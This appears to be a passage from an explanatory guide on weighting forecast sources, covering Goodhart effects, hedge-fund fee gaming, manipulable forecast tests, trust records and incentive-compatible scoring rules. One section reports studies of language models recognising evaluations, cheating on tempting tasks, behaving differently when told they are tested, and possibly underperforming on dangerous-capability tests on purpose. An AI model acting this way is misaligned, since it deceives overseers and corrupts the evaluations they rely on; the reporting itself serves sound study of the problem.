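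Auditing individual cases can uncover both adversarial gaming and faulty scorers. The analyst should check some of the sources with the highest scores, because gaming tends to be concentrated there. If she expects their quality to average 2.31 and the audit puts it at 1.54, her scores reflect something besides quality and noise, and she can shrink them further. She should also check some failures, as OpenAI did, to find out whether her scorer is rejecting good work. But audits take a lot of time, and they can't correct for cheating that the auditors don't recognise.

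Delayed scoring means judging a source only on results that arrive after it has been chosen. This works well against regressional Goodhart, because the luck that put a source on top won't carry over to new results. It also helps when the benefit of manipulation is temporary, as when a supplier delivers food on time but the food later turns out to have spoiled. It won't help with a surgeon who turns away difficult patients every year, because that inflates the later results too.

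An experiment can test for causal Goodhart. Before telling all her forecasters to write longer explanations, the analyst could ask a random half of them to do so and see whether their losses fall. If they don't, she should let forecasters choose how much to write, since length may still help her recognise the good ones as long as nobody is writing to a target.

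## Can a source without skill or good faith build a good record?

Hidden tests, audits and delayed scoring work only if poor sources eventually produce poor results. An unskilled source can sometimes keep up a good record for years, and a dishonest one can behave well until it has enough to gain from a lie. Economists have worked out how far fund managers and forecasters can do this, and their findings show the limits of what anyone can learn from results alone.

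### Copying a skilled manager's returns

Hedge funds report their returns to investors but often keep their trading strategies secret. Managers typically take 1% to 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) show that a manager with no skill can match any skilled manager's returns for a while, without knowing how the skilled manager earned them.

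He does it by selling insurance against an unlikely event. Suppose he runs a fund of $100 million and wants to beat the benchmark by 10% this year. Leaving aside the benchmark's own return, he takes these steps:

1. He picks an event with about a 1 in 11 chance, such as share prices ending the month below a certain level.
2. He sells options that will pay their buyers a total of $110 million if it happens. At a fair price, he receives $10 million for them.
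3. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps the $10 million and has gained 10%.
4. If it does happen, the fund owes everything it has.

To multiply the fund by *x*, he sells options for 1 − 1/*x* per dollar of possible payout. This price is at least as high as the chance that the options pay out, so the fund survives with probability at least 1/*x*. To match a series of returns *x*₁, …, *x*_T, the fund has to survive every year, and the probability of that is at least 1/(*x*₁ × … × *x*_T).

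| Yearly return above the benchmark | Chance of matching it for ten years |
|---|---|
| 5% | at least 61% |
| 10% | at least 38.6% |
| 20% | at least 16% |
| 50% | at least 1.7% |

Suppose 10 out of 100 managers can beat the benchmark by 10% a year, and the other 90 use this trick. After ten years, the 10 skilled managers and about 35 of the others have perfect records. An investor who picks one of these 45 at random has a 22% chance of getting a skilled manager. Ten perfect years multiply the odds of skill by 2.59, which is also the factor by which these funds outgrew the benchmark. Very high returns are better evidence of skill because the trick is less likely to produce them.

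Any clean record can hide rare failures, but this manager has, perhaps unknowingly, confined all his failures to rare cases. Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely believes he can outsmart the market may take the same risks as a con artist, and investors lose the same money. They also cite research showing that many share funds have returns like those from selling such options, though this doesn't prove that the managers intend it.

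### Why delayed bonuses and clawbacks fail

In Foster and Young's example, the benchmark is a safe return of 5% a year and the fund starts with $100 million. With typical fees, a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 10% a year earns more than $80 million over ten years, while the unskilled manager can expect more than $40 million.

Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. The unskilled manager still earns this bonus, because his fund grows every year until it crashes.

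Investors could also hold back the bonus until the end of the ten years. If the fund survives, it will have grown to $352 million and the bonus will be about $43 million. The working paper calls this the expected bonus, but its formula leaves out the 61.4% chance of a crash. With that included, the expected bonus is about $17 million. That is still a lot of money for a manager with no skill, and he also collects the yearly management fee. A clawback that recovers all past bonuses after a crash has much the same effect as a delay, since he still keeps everything if the fund survives.

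A manager who dislikes risk can open ten funds that insure against unrelated events. On average about four will survive, and the chance that all ten crash is below 1%.

Making him invest his own money in the fund doesn't deter him either. He is making fair bets with it, so on average he loses nothing.

A penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about expected earnings also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose a manager gets $40 million after ten successful years, but must first put down a deposit that he forfeits if the fund crashes. An unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so a deposit of slightly more than $25 million makes the contract a losing bet. But a skilled manager could have multiplied that $25 million by 2.59 over the same period, so by leaving it in the deposit he gives up about $40 million, as much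 as the fee.

This argument depends on skilled fund managers having an extremely profitable use for their own money. A company that sells shipping forecasts probably has no such use for its money, so it would lose only ordinary interest by putting up a deposit. Penalties may therefore separate good forecasters from bad ones better than they separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones.

The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their past returns alone. Investors also need to see the managers' positions and strategies. With that information, an investor would know about the possible $110 million payout before the event happened. But managers can deliberately make their positions hard to understand, and skilled managers may not want competitors to see them.

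The analyst could face a similar problem with a freight broker who charges 10% less than everyone else because he doesn't insure the cargo. His record will look excellent until a ship sinks. She can discover the lack of insurance much sooner by asking to see the policy.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Statisticians have found a similar problem with forecasts. To find out whether a weather forecaster knows anything, a tester might start by checking whether his average forecast chance of rain matches how often it rains. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a method that passes this test whatever the weather. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. He forecasts a 100% chance of rain when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive, and 50% when it is zero.

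After saying 50% on the first day, the forecaster in effect predicts that each day will be like the one before. His forecasts always add up to within 0.5 of the number of rainy days, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of rain. If rainy and dry days alternate, he is completely wrong every day after the first and still passes.

Calibration is a harder test, but a false expert can pass it too by using Foster and Vohra's procedure, which chooses forecasts partly at random. Without the randomness, he would fail if it rained whenever he put the chance of rain below 50% and stayed dry whenever he put it at 50% or more.

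Sandroni extended this result to a broad class of tests in 2003, and Olszewski and Sandroni then proved a more general version. Suppose a test has two properties:

- it rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at most 5% of the time
- it uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way.

Someone who knows what the test is but nothing about the subject can then pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever happens and however much data the tester collects.

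The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature chooses the weather, possibly at random, and the forecaster wins if he passes. If he knew the probabilities nature was using, he could announce them and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test rarely rejects the true probabilities. So he has a good reply to every strategy nature might use. By the minimax theorem, a player in games like this who has a good reply to every strategy also has one random strategy that works almost as well against all of them.

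Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. A player who knows how often her opponent chooses each move can always at least break even on average. She can guarantee the same result without knowing anything about her opponent by choosing each move at random with equal probability. The false expert's random strategy is much more complicated, and the theorem proves only that it exists. It may be very hard to compute.

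The forecaster also has to know the test. Suppose the tester picks one of the four possible patterns of rain over two days, and rejects him if that pattern occurs after he gave it less than a 5/8 chance. If he knows which pattern she picked, he can give it 5/8 and be sure to pass. If he doesn't, he can give only one pattern that much at a time, so there is at least one pattern that gets it no more than a quarter of the time, and the tester can beat him by picking that one. This test is far too harsh for real use, since it could also reject a true expert more than half the time, but it shows why keeping a test secret helps.

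### Asking about days that may never come

The theorem doesn't cover tests that use forecasts about situations that didn't happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes one that a false expert can't be sure of passing. Before the first day, the forecaster has to supply a complete theory, which gives the chance of rain after every possible history.

The test uses a fixed list of weather sequences. It marks off a rejection region around each one, so small that the forecaster's own theory gives the weather almost no chance of ending up there. If his theory is true, the test has no chance of rejecting it. But every theory has rejection regions around the same sequences, so however he randomises, there are some sequences on which he is certain to fail.

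A complete theory for ten days contains 1,023 forecasts, and one for thirty days contains more than a billion. The analyst could hardly ask her colleague for that many, but a software vendor could easily provide them by giving her a frozen copy of the program, which she could run on any history she liked.

Even so, the test has limited practical value. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a false expert can choose any number of days in advance and very probably avoid rejection for that long by any test that rarely rejects true experts. A test that is sure to catch him eventually may be no use if he plans to retire in ten years.

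The tester can do better if she is willing to reject some theories from the start. One of the tests in that paper compares the forecaster with someone who always says 50%. To pass, he must have given the actual sequence of outcomes a probability at least *K* times as high as the 50% forecaster did, and he must not have stayed too close to 50% too often.

If *K* = 100, a forecaster whose daily forecasts of 80% or 20% are the true probabilities will typically reach the required factor after about 24 days. If the weather is really a series of coin tosses, no forecaster has more than a 1% chance of reaching it on any given day. The same arithmetic applies to the fund manager, since someone making fair bets has at most a 1% chance of turning $1 into $100.

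The test rejects honest experts on subjects where the correct probability is usually close to 50%. It also isn't guaranteed to catch every false expert, since someone who always predicts no change will do well if the weather happens to change slowly. Still, it seems sensible for an analyst to require a source to beat a simple baseline.

Other restrictions on theories don't help as much. If only theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter are allowed, having enough data to estimate the underlying process very accurately still isn't sufficient to separate informed from uninformed experts, according to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013).

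### Testing experts against each other

A tester with several forecasters has another option. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose cross-calibration, which groups the days by what all the forecasters said and checks each forecaster's calibration within every group. Suppose two people forecast 200 days:

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Days | Rainy days |
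|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 100 | 90 |
| 10% | 50% | 100 | 10 |

Judged on his own, the second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on half of the days when he said 50%, but he is badly wrong within each row. To pass when tested alongside a true expert, he would have to give nearly the same forecasts as the expert on all but a limited number of days.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes with certainty in the long run, whatever the others do. A false expert tested alongside a true one fails with certainty, unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense. The test needs only day-by-day forecasts, not the enormous theories that the single-expert test requires.

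The test does require forecasters to commit to their answers at the same time and not collude. If one can see another's forecast first, he can copy it. If several false experts can coordinate their random choices, they can act as one and pass together. When no true expert is present and the false experts don't coordinate, a slightly stricter version of the test nearly always fails all but one of them, though the one who passes may still know nothing.

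The test also takes a lot of data. Feinberg and Stewart divide the scale into at least five bands, which gives at least 25 combinations for two sources and 125 for three. To see each combination 30 times at ten containers a week, the analyst would need at least 750 containers, or about a year and a half, for two sources and more than seven years for three. The test also has no deadline by which it must expose a false expert.

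Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler comparison, which multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and favours the forecaster with the higher product. This limits how many days a false expert can be far from the truth and still win. But it assumes that one of the forecasters is a true expert, so it can't expose a group in which everyone is bluffing.

These theorems weaken the case for learned weights less than they might seem to, because they concern tests that pass or fail a forecaster, often without comparing him with anyone else. The analyst mostly needs to know which of her sources is better. In the table above, both forecasters are calibrated, but their average squared losses are 0.09 and 0.25, so any rule that learns from losses will soon favour the first. The theorems matter more when she has only one source, or when all her sources could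 be equally ignorant.

### Trust earned on small matters

A source can be skilled and still plan to deceive the analyst. Suppose 5% of brokers are honest about every cheap container but will lie about the first expensive one. They behave exactly like the other 95% on cheap containers, so however many honest results the analyst collects on those, the chance that a given broker will lie about the first expensive one stays at 5%. The analyst can use a record to distinguish sources only if they behave differently in the cases it covers.

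A broker's overall record may hardly change after a disastrous lie. If she has made 99 honest reports and then lies once, her estimated honesty is (99 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 98%.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in connected vehicles, which share what their sensors detect. A compromised car might report almost everything correctly but omit one approaching vehicle, or report one that isn't there. An earlier method, MATE, combines a car's reports about all objects into one trust score, so true reports about other objects can outweigh the lie.

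Liu and colleagues keep the overall score but also look for cars whose reports about a particular object repeatedly conflict with what other cars detect. Each suspicious pair of car and object gets a separate Beta record, and the car's trust can't be higher than its lowest pair score. In the simulated tests, each attacker behaved honestly for ten frames and then lied for ten. The table shows the results when the cars shared lists of objects and the attacker lied about one object.

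| Lie | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an object | One score (MATE) | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hides an object | Separate records | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Invents an object | One score (MATE) | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Invents an object | Separate records | 100% | 5.6% |

With a single score, the method hardly distinguished honest cars from attackers who invented objects. Quadrupling its penalties raised detection of these attackers to 35.6%, but the method then flagged 32% of honest cars.

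It also helped to exclude a car's own reports from the evidence used to judge it. When Liu and colleagues included them, detection of invented objects fell to zero at the same threshold, partly because the scale of the scores changed. Even after the threshold was adjusted, this version flagged more of the honest cars.

The method works only if other cars can see the object and the lie lasts long enough to stand out. An attacker who lies for only one or two frames, or who keeps switching targets, may escape detection. This is a serious limitation for the analyst, because a dishonest broker may need to lie only once.

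She can make that lie less tempting. If a broker earns $1,000 a year from her and expects to keep her business for five more years, he risks about $5,000 by cheating. She shouldn't let him control a shipment on which he could gain much more than that, unless she has other protection, such as insurance or an independent inspection. His record on small shipments is good evidence of his competence, but weak evidence of what he would do with a large one.

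### Starting again under a new name

A dishonest or incompetent source can also abandon a bad record. With a uniform prior, a tool that was right on 2 of 20 containers has an estimated accuracy of 14%. If the vendor relists it under another name, the estimate goes back to 50%. A source can gain by starting over under a new name whenever its estimate falls below the one for newcomers.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that when people can change names for free, a community has to treat newcomers with some distrust, which hurts honest newcomers.

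Suppose 60 of every 100 new names belong to new sources that are right 90% of the time, and 40 belong to failed sources that have renamed themselves and are right 30% of the time. A new name is then right 66% of the time on average, so the analyst should start each one at that figure. This is unfair to the good newcomers, but not for long. If she gives the starting estimate the weight of five cases, ten correct answers in a row raise it to 89%.

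She could charge an entry fee, which makes each new name more expensive but also discourages honest newcomers who can't afford it. Or she could attach the record to something harder to replace than a product name, such as the company or the underlying model. Likewise, a fund manager's record should still include his past crashes when he starts his next fund.

### AI models that recognise tests

A source that can tell when someone is testing it could behave well during the test and differently at other times. AI models are increasingly able to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector reading that activity would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

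A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version, Opus 4.6, identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Someone who reads only a model's stated reasoning can therefore miss most of the cases in which it can identify a test.

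A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. In a 2025 study cited by *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

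Some newer models do seem to change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, so it doesn't behave well on every test.

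Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. Automated reviewers judged that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

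*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release.

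Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often guessed that they were being tested, but some guessed the wrong purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they inferred a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

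So the analyst should assume only that a model's test record may not apply to her work, not that it is too good. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks it recognises as tests and 20% of all others, and recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it will cheat on 20% of her tasks. A larger test would make the 5.6% estimate more precise but would not move it towards 20%.

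Her own log largely avoids this problem because she scores forecasts she needed anyway, about real containers, so there is no separate test for the model to detect. If she also wants to try it on made-up cases, she should mix them with real ones and stop relying on the made-up cases if the model's accuracy differs between the two.

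## Can weights be set so that honest reporting pays?

Sources may not report what they believe, even when their forecasts of real containers are scored. A proper scoring rule gives a reason to be honest to a source that only wants to minimize its expected loss. But vendors and colleagues often care more about how much the analyst relies on them relative to other sources, and a source with that goal can sometimes gain by misreporting.

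### Why a proper score is not enough

Freeman and colleagues show this for a close relative of Hedge that multiplies each weight by 1 − *η* × loss and then divides by the total. Suppose three sources start with equal weights. One believes that an event is 50% likely, and the other two report 0%. With squared loss and *η* = 0.5, the first source can expect these shares of the weight after the outcome:

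| He reports | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4667 | 0.3043 | 0.3855 |
| 53% | 0.4708 | 0.3006 | 0.3857 |
| 60% | 0.4792 | 0.2908 | 0.3850 |

His best report is about 53%. If the event happens, the other two sources each lose half their weight, so the total weight is small and any weight he keeps is a larger share of it. Near the honest report, a small reduction in his loss is worth about 18% more to him if the event happens than if it doesn't, so he gains by reporting a higher probability than he believes.

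Dividing each weight by the total causes the problem. Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers had earlier studied sources that care about their weight before this division. For those sources, multiplicative weights with a proper loss are enough to make honest reporting the best strategy.

The example proves that a source can sometimes gain weight under this rule by reporting dishonestly, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. The source gains 0.0002 of the weight, and his expected squared loss rises only from 0.25 to 0.2509. He also has to guess what the others will report.

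Other rules can reward much bigger lies. Freeman and colleagues also examine gradient descent, which shifts weight towards sources that would have pulled the average forecast closer to the outcome. Suppose a source with 1% of the weight believes an event is 10% likely, and everyone else says 0%. With a learning rate of 0.1, their formula gives him an expected weight of 1.2% if he reports 10%, and 2.5% if he reports 100%. He has so little weight that he loses almost nothing if his forecast is badly wrong.

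### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues' remedy is the Weighted-Score Update, which sets each source's new weight to

old weight × (1 − *η* × (own loss − weighted average loss))

The idea comes from betting schemes in which people wager on their own forecasts. In effect, each source bets a fraction *η* of its weight, and sources that beat the weighted average win weight from those that don't. The gains and losses cancel, so the weights still add up to 1 without rescaling. *η* can't exceed 0.5, because a source that bet everything could lose nearly all its weight on one badly wrong forecast and take a long time to recover.

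This restores honesty because a source's expected weight falls linearly as its expected loss rises, so under a proper loss it does best by reporting what it believes. A source with weight *w* also contributes to the weighted average, so its own loss changes its new weight by −*η* × *w* × (1 − *w*) × loss. The rest of the formula depends on the outcome and the other sources' reports, and *w* is fixed before the source forecasts. In the example above, the first source expects a weight of 0.3611 if he reports 50% and 0.3610 if he reports 53%.

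The rule also keeps regret low. The best source starts with a weight of 1/*K*, and its weight can never exceed 1, which limits its total advantage over the weighted average. Taking logarithms shows that regret is at most (ln *K*)/*η* + *ηT*. With *η* = √(ln *K* / *T*), this bound is 2√(*T* ln *K*).

For three sources and 1,000 outcomes, the limit is 66, compared with 47 for Hedge. But Hedge's limit covers only the forecasts that sources submit, while the limit of 66 also covers what they believe, provided they care only about their weight in the next round. When Hedge averages forecasts under squared loss, its limit is 2.2. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a rule that rewards honest reporting can come close to that.

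They tested the Weighted-Score Update on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. Each of two seasons had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, but only 302 people in one season and 375 in the other forecast every game. They drew random groups from these people. The update had almost the same regret as ordinary multiplicative weights, though Hedge did better than both.

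This suggests that the honest rule loses little accuracy compared with the rule it modifies. It can't show whether the rule makes people more honest, because every method received the same forecasts. People made those forecasts while competing for places on a public leaderboard, so some may have exaggerated already.

The guarantee is much weaker if the analyst sees only one source's forecast per round. Freeman and colleagues' version for this case sometimes picks a source at random, as EXP3 can, and has a regret limit of 2(4*T*)^(2/3) × (*K* ln *K*)^(1/3). For three sources and 1,000 outcomes, the limit is about 750, which is useless because always forecasting 50% gives a total squared loss of only 250. But on the football data, this version did only slightly worse than EXP3. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) addresses the same problem.

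### Contests with one prize

The incentive to exaggerate can be far stronger when only the top forecaster gets anything. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly and the one with the lower loss wins, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

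When only first place wins a prize, even the best forecaster can gain by misreporting. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event's true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she says 0% or 100% instead, she has an even chance of coming first.

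People do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a machine learning contest site, to predict college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the group's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which, under a common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports. Landgraf chose his entries for their chance of a prize rather than their accuracy, and entries like these also make it harder for an analyst setting weights to judge who is accurate.

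Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A fixed number of yes-or-no events has only finitely many patterns of outcomes, and a forecaster's report either wins or doesn't under each pattern. But a forecaster can hold infinitely many different beliefs, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

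Their solution is to make the prize a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score can be 1 minus the squared loss. A forecaster's chance again depends on her own score in a straight line, so honesty maximises it. For the forecaster who believes 80%, when her rival reports 90%, the chances of winning by her own estimate are:

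| She reports | Lower loss wins | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

The drawback is that no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. But this version guarantees honest reporting only if forecasters also treat the events as unrelated, meaning that news about one doesn't change their beliefs about another.

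This can take an enormous number of events. Frongillo and colleagues propose drawing the winner at random using Hedge's weights, which makes honesty only approximately optimal but needs fewer events. The table applies their formulas to 100 forecasters, aiming for a 95% chance of picking someone whose expected squared loss is within 0.1 of the best.

| How the organiser picks the winner | Events that are enough |
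|---|---|
| Lowest loss, if everyone is honest | 1,520 |
| At random, by Hedge's weights | 166,000 |
| Most lotteries won | 444,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour here increases the number of events needed by at most a constant factor. In this example the factor is about 100, which is large enough to matter to an organiser. These numbers of events are upper limits from proofs, so fewer may be enough in practice.

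An analyst may want to consult several sources at once. In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) add random noise to each source's total loss and pick the sources with the lowest noisy totals. They point out that she could also treat every possible group as a single source and apply the Weighted-Score Update, but choosing 8 sources from 100 would give her about 186 billion groups to track.

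With normally distributed noise, a source far behind can gain much more from a lucky result than it loses from an equally unlucky one, so it has reason to gamble. Laplace noise has thicker tails that keep this imbalance within a fixed limit, and Sadeghi and Fazel prove that it makes honesty approximately optimal. Their definition of honesty covers only sources that look one round ahead.

### Sources that plan further ahead

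A vendor with a yearly contract cares about its weight beyond next week. Under the Weighted-Score Update, such a source can gain by misreporting, because the size of its future bets depends on its current weight.

In Freeman and colleagues' example, two sources begin with equal weights. The first believes that today's event is 70% likely, and expects to beat the other source tomorrow. Its expected gain tomorrow is proportional to *w* × (1 − *w*), which is highest when its weight *w* is 50%. So it reports slightly less than 70% today, to keep its weight closer to 50% whatever happens. With *η* = 0.5, its best report is about 69.4%, and misreporting gains it roughly four millionths of the total weight. An analyst could reasonably ignore that, though nobody has shown that the gain is always so small.

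Frongillo and colleagues prove that under Hedge with *η* below 1/4, any report more than 4*η* from a source's belief is strictly worse for the source than some other report, whatever the other sources say. This holds for whatever mixture of future rounds the source cares about, but it assumes that each source's beliefs are fixed and that the source doesn't plan to react to what the others do later.

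For three sources and 1,000 outcomes, the recommended learning rate is about 0.01, so no sensible source would misreport by more than about 4 percentage points. Regret measured against the sources' beliefs is then at most 210, which is a weak guarantee because always saying 50% gives a total loss of 250. The limit of 2.2 for Hedge depends on a learning rate of 0.5, which is too high for this honesty result to apply. A lower rate gives sources less reason to misreport, but the analyst then takes longer to learn which of them are good.

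Until recently, nobody had proved that a method could combine exact honesty with low regret for sources that look far ahead. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, did so with a lottery for penalty points:

1. For each past outcome, pick one source at random.
2. Give that source a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4.
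3. Follow the source with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.
4. After the next outcome, discard all the points and draw again.

For the late container in the analyst's first week, the colleague would have a 23% chance of getting a point, the tool 21% and the language model 19%. Those chances are so similar that the method learns very slowly. If two of three sources have average losses of 0.1 and 0.2, it takes about 14,000 outcomes for the better one to have a 95% chance of having fewer points than the other. At ten containers a week, that would take 27 years.

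With *N* sources, the regret limit grows as √(*TN*) × log *T*, compared with √(*T* ln *N*) when every source is honest anyway. The method learns slowly because it uses only one source's loss for each outcome. Giving every source its own draw would speed up learning, but the draws would then share an outcome and the proof of honesty would fail. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that exact honesty always requires a limit of at least √(*TN*), but they haven't proved it. Their version for seeing only one source per round has a limit proportional to *T*^(2/3) × *N*^(1/3) × log *T*.

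Their proof requires sources to treat rounds as unrelated. Ten containers on the same ship would violate this, since news about one changes what a source believes about the other nine. For someone with a few hundred containers, the Weighted-Score Update seems the better choice. It learns much faster, and sources gain very little from the known ways to exploit it. Freeman and colleagues also expect it to work better in practice than an earlier lottery method they designed for forward-looking sources.

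### What the guarantees assume

These results all assume that sources can predict outcomes but not influence them. A broker who thinks a container has a 70% chance of being late, and reports 70%, expects a squared loss of 0.21. If he can hold up the customs papers, he can forecast 100%, delay the container and have a loss of zero. A proper score then rewards him for causing the delay.

The guarantees also assume that each source is a separate party acting alone. If the analyst gives three sources equal starting weights, each gets one third of the total. A vendor who enters the same tool under a second name gets two of four equal weights, or half the total, without forecasting any better. The analyst can prevent this by giving each company one starting weight, however many names it uses.

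Collusion is harder to detect. Suppose there are three equally weighted sources. One believes an event is 50% likely, another believes it is 90% likely, and these two agree to both report 70%. Their average squared loss falls by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, so the Weighted-Score Update is certain to give them more combined weight than honest reports would, at the third source's expense. The person weighting the sources gets the same average forecast for that event, but she can no longer learn which of the two is better.

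Finally, the source must have nothing to gain from its forecast outside the scheme. Suppose holding all the weight would be worth $10,000 to a source. In the three-source example with *η* = 0.5, a source that believes 50% but reports 70% gives up an expected 0.0044 of the weight, or $44. With the learning rate of 0.033 derived from the regret bound for 1,000 outcomes, it gives up only about $3. A broker who earns a $100 commission whenever a gloomy forecast persuades her to pay for express delivery would still gain by exaggerating, so she should find out who else pays her sources.
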